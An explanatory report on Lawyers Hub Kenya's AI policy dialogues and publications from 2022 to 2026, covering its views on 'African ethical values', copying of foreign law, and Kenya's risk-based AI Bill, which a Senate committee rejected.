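# Lawyers Hub Kenya's AI policy dialogues and its positions on AI governance in Africa

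## What is Lawyers Hub, and what do its AI policy dialogues do?

Lawyers Hub is a law and technology organisation in Nairobi, Kenya, that works on digital policy across Africa. It trains lawyers, helps startups comply with regulation, publishes research, and brings together officials, judges, lawyers and companies to discuss how governments should regulate new technology. Artificial intelligence has been a regular subject of these meetings since June 2022, when its annual festival had the theme "Africa-Europe Artificial Intelligence Policy Dialogue". The dialogues range from an afternoon webinar to a conference spread over several cities. They are not official negotiations, and Lawyers Hub has no public mandate, so it can influence law only through the people who attend and the texts it publishes.

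### The organisation and its funders

Linda Bonyo, an advocate of the High Court of Kenya who started out in commercial and immigration law, founded Lawyers Hub. Stanford Law School's short profile, *Linda Bonyo*, dates the founding to 2017, under the name Lawyers innovation Hub. *Lawyers Hub Supports Legaltech Innovation in Kenya* (Koba, 2023) also gives 2017, while The Benchmark, a Nigerian outlet, gives 2018.

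Bonyo is still chief executive and also has a private technology law firm, Bonyo Law. Harvard Kennedy School's *Linda Bonyo* lists her outside posts on two World Economic Forum councils, the African Union's working group on AI, the technical committee for the Union's data policy framework and, since 2025, a United Nations working group on data governance. She has advised African governments as a consultant to the UN Economic Commission for Africa and to GIZ, the German development agency. In July 2026 she co-chaired the human rights cluster at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva; Research ICT Africa's *AI Futures* (2026) also records her selection as a thematic chair. These roles make Lawyers Hub's own influence hard to isolate, since a government adviser who met Bonyo at an African Union committee may never have been to a Lawyers Hub event.

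Lawyers Hub's best-known programme is the Africa Law Tech Festival, a conference that has run since 2020. The Africa Digital Policy Institute runs training and masterclasses, and a startup law accelerator continues Lawyers Hub's early work with young companies. The Africa AI Policy Lab publishes research on AI policy and, since 2026, an index that scores African states on AI governance.

Funding figures are scarce. *Lawyers Hub*, a grant record from the philanthropic foundation Luminate, lists US$75,000 committed in 2022. Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic investor, backed the festival for a third year in 2022, according to TheNigeriaLawyer (2022). The French development agency, Agence Française de Développement (AFD), hosted part of the 2022 dialogue and supported the organisation's 2026 report. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped fund the 2024 report, and UNESCO, the UN's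 education and culture agency, co-hosted a series of webinars. For the 2023 festival, Lawyers Hub's *Africa Law Tech Festival* lists the Open Society Foundations, GIZ, Mozilla and Kenya's data protection regulator among the contributors. Most of the named funders are European or American, which is slightly awkward for an organisation that wants Africans to write their own rules, but not unusual in African digital policy.

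### The law around the dialogues

Data protection law reached most of Africa before any law on AI did. According to the 2026 Lawyers Hub report, as summarised by iAfrica (2026), about 45 African countries have enacted a data protection statute, and 39 have a working data protection authority to enforce it, up from fewer than ten in 2015. In countries without an AI regulator, the data protection authority is often the only public body with a say over AI.

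National AI strategies, which set out a government's priorities but are not legally binding, are more recent. Mauritius published the first in 2018, and over a dozen African states have followed, according to Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). Lawyers Hub's slightly later *Bridging the Gap* (2026) counts about 15 states with a formal AI framework and 24 more drafting one, which leaves roughly 15 of the continent's 54 with neither. Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled draft AI laws, Yilma and Mutung'u write. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 after AI-generated academic and legal references were found in the gazetted text.

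The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, endorsed in July 2024, covers 2025 to 2030 and is also non-binding. Regulators, judges and campaigners spent five days assessing it in Accra in the autumn of 2026. One participant's account, APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* (2026), says the strategy makes strong commitments to human rights and inclusion but has few mechanisms to fund or enforce them.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, is the foreign law that African drafters most need to take into account. *The AI Scramble* (Gichana, 2026) lists the Act's four tiers of AI systems as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. The Act bans uses in the top tier, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide on credit, must meet the strictest requirements, including technical documentation, risk management and human oversight.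 Limited-risk systems mainly have to be transparent, for example by telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI is minimal-risk, and the Act leaves it almost unregulated. Scholars call the spread of EU rules abroad the Brussels effect. It happens partly because foreign companies that sell into Europe, including those in Nairobi, have to comply, and partly because foreign legislatures imitate the rules.

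### The Africa–Europe dialogue of June 2022

The festival's first two editions were about technology policy in general, and the second took place online. AI became the theme in 2022, when the EU's AI law was still a proposal. Lawyers Hub planned to open the programme with a digital rights concert in Nairobi, followed by a two-day conference there and a policy hackathon in Paris. It also announced dialogues in Accra, Cape Town, Lagos, Geneva, Brussels and London, and a visit to re:publica, a large conference on digital society in Berlin. Besides AI, the agenda included digital trade and electoral governance; Kenya was two months from a general election.

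Sources give different dates for the 2022 festival. TheNigeriaLawyer's announcement gives 2–18 June, while BAKE's *Lawyers Hub Kenya launches Africa LawTech Festival 2022* (2022), otherwise almost the same text, gives 5–18 June, and AFD gave 2–16 June. All three are advance notices, so they show only what Lawyers Hub intended. A photograph in PCTechMag's *Lawyers Hub Will Gather a Wide Array of Players* (2023) shows a panel at the 2022 festival in Nairobi, so that part did take place. The evidence for the smaller dialogues in Accra, Lagos and elsewhere is limited to the announcement.

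At this point, the organisers mostly wanted to understand Europe's approach. Bonyo presented the festival as a way for policymakers, lawyers and startups to grasp the legal context in which Europe makes its laws. Robert Karanja of Omidyar Network recalled that similar frameworks multiplied in Africa after the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, came into force in 2018. AI rules looked likely to spread the same way, so it made sense to study the European model before African countries copied it. The demand that Africans help write the rules became prominent later, in the 2026 report.

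AFD's programme scheduled the Paris conference for 14 June, from nine to six, at the agency's headquarters and online. AFD's *Economic development, digital trade and democracy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022) says the wider event was meant to promote collaboration on AI policy between the two continents, an understanding of best practice, and alliances among their leaders in technology policy. These are the aims of a networking event, and the notice does not commit either side to a text or a follow-up.

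The hackathon's announced aim was to produce an AI Policy Roadmap for Africa. In a policy hackathon, teams develop proposals in a day or two, as in a programming contest. But under the heading "AI Policy Directions for Africa", the call for participants, *Africa Law Tech Festival 2022 "Policy Dialogue on AI"* (2022), asked people to look for opportunities to apply AI to digital trade, elections and other fields. Finding uses for AI doesn't require drafting rules for it, so a team could have followed the call closely without writing any policy.

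The roadmap promised from the 2022 dialogue does not appear to have been published. Lawyers Hub's list of past festivals gives the 2022 edition's theme and dates but does not mention a roadmap. An unpublished draft may exist, or the ideas may have gone into later reports.

### Trade, courts and the United Nations, 2023–2025

In 2023 AI shrank to one of the festival's five strands. Kabando's *Digital trade and AI regulation dominate Africa Law Tech Festival, 2023* (2023) reports that the festival focused on digital trade under the African Continental Free Trade Area, with an "AI & Business Summit" alongside sessions on e-commerce, data flows, digital infrastructure and climate over two days in July. (Lawyers Hub's festival page gives the dates as both 11–12 and 12–13 July; PCTechMag gives 11–12 July.) *Transforming Africa's digital landscape at the Africa Law Tech Festival 2023* (2023), by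 Research ICT Africa, a participating institute, is nearly all about trade, data governance and public infrastructure, and mentions AI only in its list of summits.

The guests were prominent, however. Kabando names members of parliament from Malawi, Ghana and Tanzania, a member of the European Parliament, the data commissioners of Kenya and Ghana, and bar association leaders from about a dozen countries. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, gave the keynote and proposed a governing body for AI that would protect human rights.

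Gill also launched that year's hackathon, which offered up to US$5,000 to the top three teams. Teams were asked what the governance framework for AI in African digital trade was, and how AI might keep an online register of laws up to date. One problem statement was based on the premise that Africa had 34 "AI regulation acts". That figure cannot be right, because Lawyers Hub itself counted only about 15 states with any AI framework three years later; perhaps it referred to data protection laws. About ten teams pitched, and the examples Kabando gives are products, such as tools for cross-border trade and an AI document translator.

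Around the time of the same festival, Lawyers Hub released two reports, one on legal technology and one on AI in African judicial systems. The second examined how far courts and lawyers in selected countries had adopted AI. Rwanda's chief justice, Faustin Ntezilyayo, responded that the continent's courts should use AI widely and invest more in it. Lawyers Hub has continued to address courts since then.

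Lawyers Hub also held a smaller meeting on global AI rules. In December 2023 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report on how the world might govern the technology, and Lawyers Hub invited people on a Kenyan digital policy mailing list to discuss Africa's input to it. The undated invitation, *UN Interim Report on Artificial Intelligence*, was for a session at three o'clock the same afternoon. It may have been a last reminder for a well-prepared consultation, but it mentions no written submission, and none has been found.

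Lawyers Hub then held three webinars with UNESCO in 2024 on gender, AI and law, which its *Legal Tech Insights* dates to 18 April, 23 May and 20 June. The first covered gender, AI and the rule of law, and the second covered women's and gender rights in African legal systems. The third was about how African judiciaries could consider gender in their governance of AI. Its speakers included the chief of staff to Kenya's chief justice, the deputy registrar of the East African Court of Justice and a Ghanaian judge. Such officials can change how a court buys or uses software without waiting for a parliament, and in that respect the webinar could influence practice more directly than the much larger festivals.

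AI was again the festival's main theme on 26–27 August 2024, this time alongside education. That month, Lawyers Hub published *5 Years of AI Regulation in Africa*, which Bonyo edited with Risper Onyango and Dickson Ogugu. It surveys AI policy on the continent from 2019 to 2024 and argues for rules that reflect African ethical values.

The 2025 festival, on 15–16 July, had the broader theme "Disruptions & Adjustments". Justice Isaac Lenaola of Kenya's Supreme Court delivered the keynote on behalf of Chief Justice Martha Koome. According to the Judiciary of Kenya's *Supreme Court Judge Isaac Lenaola speaks at the Africa Law Tech Festival* (2025), he said that the courts could not stay out of digital transformation, and spoke about how technology was affecting court users and access to justice.

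### Nairobi and Geneva, 2026

Lawyers Hub launched its second major text on AI, *Africa–Europe Cooperation on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in Nairobi on 12 May 2026 at the Africa Forward Summit, a French-Kenyan gathering of heads of state and government. AFD's *Africa Forward summit* (2026) presents the event as part of a changing relationship between France and Africa. Clara Chappaz, a French official who works on digital policy, gave one of the keynotes. Bitange Ndemo, an academic and former senior official in Kenya's ICT ministry, also spoke. Many Kenyans associate him with the country's early internet reforms.

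Accounts of the authorship differ slightly. TechTrends' *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa's Growing Influence in AI Policy* (2026) says Lawyers Hub developed the study in partnership with AFD, while AFD's *Defining an alternative path for AI governance in the Global South* (2026) says Lawyers Hub produced it with AFD's support. Either way, a French public institution backed a report on what Africa should ask of Europe, and the launch took place at a summit that France co-hosted. The report is therefore not a purely African negotiating position, though this does not make its proposals wrong, and several of them ask Europe for money or a share of its authority.

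Two months later, Lawyers Hub held an Africa AI Governance Summit in Geneva alongside the UN's Global Dialogue and launched the Africa AI Governance Index. Ninety-seven fellows, working in their home countries, scored the 54 African states on 80 indicators each. Every sub-region scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. Lawyers Hub, which itself mainly produces documents, concludes that the next phase must be about "budgets and staff, not more documents".

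The *Engagement Calendar* of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, listed in advance a further festival in Nairobi on 9–10 August 2026. Whether the event went ahead is unconfirmed.

### What comes out of a dialogue

The dialogues mostly produce contacts, but how many is uncertain because every attendance figure comes from the organisers. They claimed over 1,200 people in 2020 and over 7,500 for the 2021 online edition. Later sources repeat a figure of more than 2,000 delegates from 40 or more countries. It appears in Research ICT Africa's account of 2023, in Silicon Africa's *Nairobi to Host This Year's Africa Law Tech Festival* (2025) as the expected turnout, and in ICANN's listing for 2026. Because the figure stays the same for three years, both before and after the event, it looks more like a standard description than a headcount. The festival page also advertises 11,000 attendees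 from 75 countries, but does not make clear whether that is a running total.

Some contacts have lasted. AFD hosted a conference day in 2022 and four years later supported a full report on the same subject, Africa and Europe on AI. This is probably the best-documented outcome of the first AI dialogue.

The webinars led to articles with findings and recommendations, and Lawyers Hub's *Knowledge Hub* offers policy maps, reports and memoranda, which include policy briefs and legal analyses. Lawyers Hub's *Africa AI Policy Monthly Review* (2024), a digest of news by region, first appeared in September 2024. Its first issue led with the Nigerian Bar Association's guidelines on AI for lawyers. A "legislative tracker" in the same issue had six entries, none of them an AI statute in force. They included a Zambian strategy about to launch, Tanzanian safety standards still in preparation and an Egyptian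 plan for automatic transcription in courtrooms. A digest like this is useful to a ministry official with no research staff, provided it keeps appearing. It is unclear how regularly it did. One version of the archive, Lawyers Hub's *Africa AI Policy Monthly Review*, advertises twelve monthly reports but lists only the first.

There is little evidence that any of this changed a law. The 2022 announcement credited the festivals with a "key role" in informing African policymaking, PCTechMag printed the same sentence a year later, and Silicon Africa ran a version of it in 2025, but none of them names a law or policy. The only specific credit is to Bonyo herself, in a trade-press item, *TechCrunch features Kenya's Lawyers Hub as it "gains traction"*, which mentions her contribution to Kenya's Data Protection Act without explaining what she contributed. Kenya passed that Act in 2019, before the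 first festival and well before the AI dialogues.

No similar credit has emerged for an AI law or strategy. Such influence is often hard to trace. A data commissioner may hear an argument on a panel and use it in a drafting meeting two years later, and Bonyo's seat on the African Union's AI working group gives her a way to make her case that leaves little public record. Lawyers Hub is also invited to consultations, such as a breakfast meeting that Kenya's interior ministry held with civil society groups on the country's new digital identity system. But being consulted doesn't mean it changed the outcome. The memoranda would be the best place to look for firmer evidence, because readers can compare their recommendations with the clauses governments later adopted.

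## What does it say African AI rules should be built on?

Lawyers Hub wants African AI law to start from African needs and "African ethical values", and to take from foreign law only what suits the continent. It argues this at length in the opening and closing chapters of *5 Years of AI Regulation in Africa*, its August 2024 survey. Most of the survey reviews strategies, bills and task forces country by country. A companion report on courts and some remarks by Bonyo on women in AI show more clearly what "local context" might mean in practice.

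### The case for a different start

Lawyers Hub begins its argument with development. It describes a continent of 1.5 billion people with a median age of 19.2, more than half of the world's poor, and youth unemployment of around 11%. In most of Africa, fewer than one household in five has access to formal financial services. Lawyers Hub argues that AI could help with much of this, especially in farming, which employs over 65% of the labour force. One of its examples is an app from the Cameroonian company Agrix Tech. A farmer uploads a photo of a sick fruit, and in about ten seconds the app names the disease and reads out a treatment in the local language, which helps the many people in the area who cannot read.

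The economic forecasts are less reliable. Lawyers Hub repeats an estimate that AI could add $1.5 trillion to the African economy, which it equates with half of the continent's GDP. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) equates the same sum with 6% of GDP. Lawyers Hub also promises new jobs for data scientists and network engineers without accounting for possible job losses from automation, which the African Union lists among the main risks.

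The editors see a "chance to begin differently" because AI is at an early stage in Africa. They argue that governments can still prepare for it, learn from the West's mistakes, and borrow only the parts of Western law that favour Africans.

This is true of building AI, but less so of using it. The survey's own chapter on southern Africa describes public bodies and companies adopting AI rapidly, and quotes a warning that Botswana uses facial recognition without privacy guidelines. An imported system comes with its maker's design choices, and a government may have little time to study it before it is used. Lawyers Hub also doesn't list the Western mistakes it has in mind.

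### Seven barriers, and copying syndrome

Lawyers Hub names seven barriers to regulation:

1. Technology moves faster than legislatures.
2. AI covers many techniques and uses, so a single rule would be too strict in some settings and too lax in others.
3. Governments dealing with insecurity, economic trouble or political instability have more urgent priorities.
4. Expertise is scarce, and most of it is in private companies.
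5. AI is so new in Africa that regulators have few local cases to learn from.
6. Regulators have to protect citizens without stifling innovation, which Lawyers Hub thinks existing technology taxes and startup acts have failed to do.
7. Countries copy foreign technology laws without adapting them, which Lawyers Hub calls copying syndrome.

Lawyers Hub describes the early stage of African AI as an advantage in the introduction and as an obstacle here. It could be both, since a government may have time to prepare but very little evidence to work from. But the two descriptions suggest different policies. A government that wants to use its head start should legislate soon, while one with no local cases might do better to wait, or to regulate only uses that have already hurt people. Lawyers Hub asks for "adaptive, forward-looking regulations", which leaves the choice open.

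Lawyers Hub's example of copying syndrome is the EU's GDPR. It argues that countries that replicate the GDPR end up with a law that ignores local needs and requires infrastructure and money they don't have, which can stifle innovation and keep them dependent on foreign standards. The argument is plausible, because a right to complain to a regulator is worth little if the regulator has no investigators. But Lawyers Hub doesn't name any country that copied badly or any clause that failed, so the claim is hard to check.

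Its own figures also suggest that copying European rules has done some good. The data protection laws of 25 African countries give people limited protection against certain decisions that software makes alone, such as profiling someone's character, and the GDPR has a very similar article. Where there is no AI law, someone refused a loan by a computer may depend on that protection.

The other barriers also lead to copying. A ministry with few experts and more urgent problems will copy because it takes little work, and a warning against copying doesn't give the ministry the staff to draft something better.

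Adapting law to local conditions also requires accurate local information, but the survey contradicts itself about four West African countries. It lists Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal among eight countries whose data laws do not appear to regulate automated processing, but its table for West Africa marks all three as having data laws that address AI. The table also lists Ghana as having no national AI strategy, although the text describes the launch of one in 2022.

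### Harm and its remedies

Lawyers Hub expects AI to reinforce existing inequality, partly because few Africans help build the systems. It also warns that weak governance and ethnic, tribal and religious divisions will "maximise the damage". It gives no example, but a lending model trained on past loans could discriminate by ethnicity, even without data on ethnicity, by treating a home district or surname as a sign of bad credit.

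The best-documented harm is to Kenyan workers. Lawyers Hub cites a 2023 *Time* magazine investigation into OpenAI's effort to make ChatGPT less toxic. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya. Many of them described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide. The data labellers who read and classified the snippets for Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

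A foreign AI law would probably miss this local problem, because the harm occurs while a company is making the product, in a country that may have few of its customers. A Kenyan statute could set minimum pay for data labelling, or require counselling and limits on exposure. Lawyers Hub recommends none of these measures. Its closing chapter discusses training AI developers at length but doesn't address the labellers' conditions.

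On data, Lawyers Hub cites Seydina Ndiaye, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, who fears that multinationals will impose their products across the continent and leave no room for local ones. Foreign companies already own most of the data Africa generates, and most African AI experts work abroad. Critics call this data colonialism. African governments sometimes take part in it. According to a footnote in the survey, Zimbabwe sent images of its citizens to China in exchange for facial recognition technology from the company CloudWalk.

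Lawyers Hub wants regular audits of AI systems for bias, rules that put fairness, transparency and accountability first, and government monitoring of harm to vulnerable groups. It also wants women, young people, rural communities and marginalised groups to help develop AI, with scholarships and mentoring to support them. It says countries should agree on regional standards and share data, expertise and computing infrastructure.

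Audits would probably do the most to protect people, but Lawyers Hub doesn't specify who would carry them out, how often, or what would happen to a system that failed. Those details matter more where experts are scarce. Lawyers Hub also asks policymakers to remove "complex regulatory requirements" that keep startups out of the market, and a compulsory audit could easily be one of them.

The survey doesn't discuss dangers from highly capable AI, such as people losing control of a system or using one to cause a catastrophe. It mentions *The Terminator* only as an example of how people picture the technology. It comes closest to the subject when it notes that Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI risk. It also mentions the African Union's proposal for an ethics board to review research on new large-scale AI systems. The board would rarely see the most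 capable models unless foreign companies submitted their work to it. The omission is understandable in 2024, when underpaid labellers and biased software were more immediate concerns, but Africans would also be exposed to an accident with a foreign system.

### Local context in courts and for women

Lawyers Hub's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Judicial Systems in Africa* (2024) is more specific about context. Before colonial rule, chiefs and elders generally applied unwritten customary law, aiming more for reconciliation and compensation than for punishment. Communities in southern Africa still meet in a *lekgotla* to talk through problems. Colonial governments put European law above these systems. In East Africa, courts had to follow English law as it stood on a fixed date in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century. Many Africans regarded colonial courts as foreign and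 illegitimate.

This history supports the warning about copying better than the GDPR example does, although colonial powers imposed the earlier laws, while today's parliaments choose what to copy. It also matters for AI. Courts in several countries now keep electronic records, and Kenya's case-tracking system alone had captured 1,359,297 cases. A legal research tool trained on such records would cover the decisions of formal courts but not those of a *lekgotla*, which is oral. In South Africa, Malawi or Namibia, where traditional authorities still settle disputes over inheritance and land boundaries, the tool would give an incomplete account of the law people live under.

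The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published Bonyo's comments on women in *Deliberate, inclusive AI policies to empower women in Africa* (2024). Her OECD profile lists it among her publications, but it is an account of a March 2024 panel where she was one of several speakers. She said raising capital is one of the hardest things for African women who found AI companies. She described pay gaps between men and women who work remotely for the same Silicon Valley firm, and deepfakes aimed at women in politics. She also said women need visas and travel support to attend AI policy conferences.

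The African Union already has a treaty on women's rights, the Maputo Protocol, but Bonyo pointed out that national practice often doesn't reflect it. *Why gender-inclusive AI matters for Africa*, by the European think tank ECDPM, finds a similar gap in the African Union's digital policies, including its AI strategy. These policies promote inclusive growth but don't adequately build in gender equality.

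Most of what Bonyo asked for falls outside AI law. Embassies decide on visas, and startup capital comes from investors and development banks. She opposed banning everything and preferred to use policy as an incentive for AI development. She was also happy to learn from European schemes such as Erasmus, the student exchange programme. "We have our own context," she told the panel, by which she meant that Europe has been discussing data protection for over 50 years and Africa has not.

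### What would "African ethical values" change in a statute?

Lawyers Hub never lists the values, so anyone drafting rules would have to find them elsewhere. The African Union is a little more specific. It names Ubuntu, an ethic that defines people through their relationships with others, and warns that AI could damage social cohesion, national sovereignty and indigenous knowledge.

A law built on this basis could require a company to get a community's consent, as well as any individual's, before training a model on traditional medicine or folklore. After a harmful decision, it could require mediation and compensation for the whole group, in line with the customary preference for repairing relationships. Bias tests could cover ethnicity and language. Such a law would differ noticeably from the EU AI Act, which relies mainly on duties for companies and fines for breaking them.

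But Lawyers Hub proposes nothing like this. Fairness, transparency and accountability appear in most international statements on AI ethics, and a law based on them could look much the same in Kenya as in the EU.

An appeal to shared values also leaves open whose values count. The courts report acknowledges that customary law varied widely across the continent. Not every custom deserves a place in a statute. Conrad Tucker of Carnegie Mellon University Africa told the OECD panel that cultural attitudes still hold women back in AI and that "we need to move beyond this". The Maputo Protocol and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights would be a firmer basis for AI rules. Both are African texts, and a court can interpret a treaty more easily than an appeal to shared values.

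### Uniform rules, and a European passage

Lawyers Hub also wants the same obligations across Africa, which is difficult to combine with rules fitted to each country. African countries could ease this by agreeing on one audit format, so that a Ghanaian startup could test its product once and sell it in Kenya, while each country decided which uses to restrict and who enforces the rules. A February 2024 draft from the African Union Development Agency, described in the survey, includes some parts of such an arrangement, namely standards and certification bodies as well as national AI councils. Lawyers Hub doesn't say which rules should be common and which local.

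The survey's argument for uniformity closely resembles one in Recital 3 of the EU AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 3 Consistent and high level of protection*). Another sentence in the survey, on the values that African rules should preserve, is nearly identical to a June 2023 amendment to the draft Act, which the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's official journal.

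| Lawyers Hub, August 2024 | European wording | Source of the European wording |
|---|---|---|
| "preserve the values of the country and continent" | "preserve the values of the Union" | European Parliament |
| "individuals, companies, democracy and rule of law and the environment" | "individuals, companies, democracy and rule of law and the environment" | European Parliament |
| "consistent and high level of protection across the continent" | "consistent and high level of protection throughout the Union" | ai-act-law.eu |
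| "free circulation, deployment, and uptake of AI technologies" | "free circulation, innovation, deployment and the uptake of AI systems" | ai-act-law.eu |
| "uniform obligations and protections" | "uniform obligations for operators" | ai-act-law.eu |

The match is too close to be a coincidence. The survey's sentence on values follows the 2023 draft of the EU law. The EU reworded that sentence before enacting the law, as ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 2 Regulation in balance with the values of the Union* shows. Lawyers Hub credits neither passage to the EU. The wording may have come through another document, since the chapter openly borrows from the African Union's strategy. Still, the sentence on African values is the EU's sentence with the place names changed, and it comes just after a recommendation to "prevent the copying of foreign regulations".

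This doesn't refute the warning and, if anything, shows how easily even an organisation that campaigns against copying can do it. Borrowing a paragraph for a report is also less serious than enacting a foreign statute, and Lawyers Hub has always allowed for borrowing what suits Africa. But it doesn't explain why this passage suits Africa, as that position requires.

There is good reason to doubt that it does. Recital 3 relies on Article 114 of an EU treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for its single market. The African Union has no comparable power over its members and depends on each state to ratify what it agrees. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data was adopted in 2014 but came into force only in 2023, and by the survey's count just 15 countries had ratified it.

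## Does it support risk-based law on the European model?

Lawyers Hub has neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected risk-based regulation, which sets stricter duties for AI systems whose use could do more harm. In its 2024 survey, it writes that policies and regulatory frameworks from the Global North "should only serve to provide a structure" for African AI. A parliament could follow that advice by borrowing the EU's four tiers and deciding which uses belong in each. Tiers could also address Lawyers Hub's complaint that a single rule would be too strict for some kinds of AI and too lax for others, but Lawyers Hub doesn't draw that conclusion.

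The 2026 report discusses an actual risk-based proposal, Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill. According to iAfrica's summary (2026), the Bill is among the most comprehensive AI laws yet attempted in Africa, and its risk classes are modelled on the EU's. The summary also reports a concern about enforcement, with Lawyers Hub warning that the Bill's credibility depends on funding the new regulator. It mentions no objection from Lawyers Hub to the European classes, though the organisation's concern about copying syndrome might have led it to ask whether they suit Kenya. The comparison with lighter British and Singaporean rules in Gichana's article on the report appears to be Gichana's own.

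No Lawyers Hub memorandum to the Senate on the Bill has come to light, though that would have been the natural place for a Nairobi law organisation to take a position. Lawyers Hub may have made its case in private or at a hearing. Amnesty International Kenya and Watoto Watch Network sent a joint memorandum in May 2026, *AI Bill- Child Online Protection Memorandum* (2026), objecting that the Bill has no provision protecting children from AI.

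### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored the Bill, which appeared on 19 February 2026. Kenya's High Court had issued an order on an urgent petition two weeks earlier, according to iAfrica. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality. The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained* covered a March radio interview in which Nyamu defended the Bill as a way to close gaps in older laws without limiting the use of AI.

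According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the Senate's summary, a new AI Commissioner would sort AI systems into four classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The President would appoint the Commissioner for a five-year term, with Parliament's approval. Systems posing unacceptable risk would be illegal, apart from exceptions set by regulation.

The Bill departs most from its European model in which systems it classes as high-risk. It includes systems used in "critical sectors", including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. The EU AI Act classifies systems by specific use, and many of these uses are listed in its Annex III. An app that identifies crop disease from a photo would normally escape the EU's high-risk duties, but in Kenya it could be high-risk simply because it is used in agriculture. Lawyers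 Hub's 2024 survey presents such an app, from Cameroon, as an example of why Africa needs AI.

Before deploying a high-risk system, a company would have to assess the system's risks and effect on human rights, and act to reduce any harm. It would also have to make the system's decisions traceable and explainable, protect the system against attack and comply with the Data Protection Act. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) adds that the company would have to keep records of inputs, training data, outputs and performance for at least five years.

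All providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their systems, would have to disclose what a system is for, how much of the work it automates and what they have done about bias. The law firm Bowmans calls one such universal duty arguably disproportionate for low-risk systems. Universal duties weaken the case for having risk classes, since risk-based regulation is meant to leave harmless software mostly alone.

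The penalties are criminal. Running a banned system, or a high-risk one without the required assessment, could bring a fine of up to five million shillings (nearly US$40,000), two years in prison, or both. Failing to make the required disclosures could bring a fine of up to one million shillings or six months in prison. Directors who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty.

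The Bill has not become law. The Senate's ICT committee was due to report on it by 2 May, but in August Mzalendo's parliamentary tracking page, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), still listed it as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote. In October the committee rejected it. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee thought heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi also mentions fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, neither of which is in the Senate's summary. On 4 December Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed. This recommendation is not a vote of the full Senate, but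 the Bill's prospects look poor.

### Would money make the Bill credible?

Almost everything in the Bill depends on the Commissioner, so Lawyers Hub is right to worry about the budget. The Commissioner would classify systems, write the guidelines for assessments, review assessments for public bodies, keep a public register of high-risk systems and investigate complaints. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, points out that the Bill sets no clear criteria for the risk classes. The Bill leaves the criteria to later regulations, on which the minister would have to consult the Commissioner. If the Commissioner's office had no staff, a lender might not know whether its software was high-risk, even though skipping the assessment for a high-risk system would be a crime.

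The Senate's summary lists the National Assembly, grants and gifts, and the office's own earnings as sources of money, but mentions no minimum budget. It also requires the Commissioner to submit spending estimates at least three months before the financial year, which in Kenya starts on 1 July. A Commissioner who took office in April would therefore miss the deadline for that year's budget, and the office could rely for more than a year on money that someone else had set aside. Lawyers Hub's condition, as iAfrica puts it, is that the office be funded "from day one", which would need a separate arrangement before the appointment.

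But iAfrica goes too far in saying that the Bill's credibility depends "entirely" on this funding. A well-funded Commissioner would still have to enforce a law that treats a crop app like a credit score and has no protections for children. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, a University of Nairobi briefing paper on the 2026 Bill, Latif (2026) suggests that the Bill addresses what AI can do to individuals but misses its effects on a country. Lawyers Hub's concerns about data colonialism and foreign ownership are mostly about these national effects. The Bill requires companies to assess the effect of AI on jobs, but the Senate's summary of this duty covers displaced workers and retraining. It does not mention pay or counselling for the Kenyan data labellers whose treatment Lawyers Hub described in 2024.

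### Strategies without institutions

Lawyers Hub similarly argues that governments across Africa are writing AI strategies faster than they are building the institutions to carry them out. According to iAfrica, 52 of 54 African states signed the 2025 Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, but AFD, the report's French backer, also sees implementation as the main challenge. It says that officials and AI specialists at a March 2026 meeting in Nairobi named obstacles including shortages of computing capacity, skills and institutional capacity.

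The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI supports the general picture. African countries averaged 21.79 out of 100, the lowest of any region, against 35 worldwide, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns*. The index's publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, also sees institutional capacity as one of the main obstacles.

The report's two national examples are weaker. Zimbabwe launched an ambitious AI strategy in 2026, and none of the bodies it proposed was operating when Lawyers Hub published in May. This fits the gap Lawyers Hub describes, but the strategy was at most a few months old, and few governments set up several public bodies that quickly. Zimbabwe will be better evidence if the bodies are still not operating in 2028.

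South Africa withdrew its draft policy over AI-generated references. Lawyers Hub sensibly concludes that governments should check their own policymaking as strictly as they want companies to check AI systems. A ministry with more experts might have caught the references. But South Africa already had a ministry and an expert advisory council on AI and still failed to check the draft properly, so a new institution would not necessarily have prevented the failure.

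African governments have a longer record with data protection. Most countries with a data protection law now have a working authority, though roughly six have a law but no working authority to enforce it. Building these regulators has taken a decade, and according to TechTrends, the report found that enforcement is still uneven.

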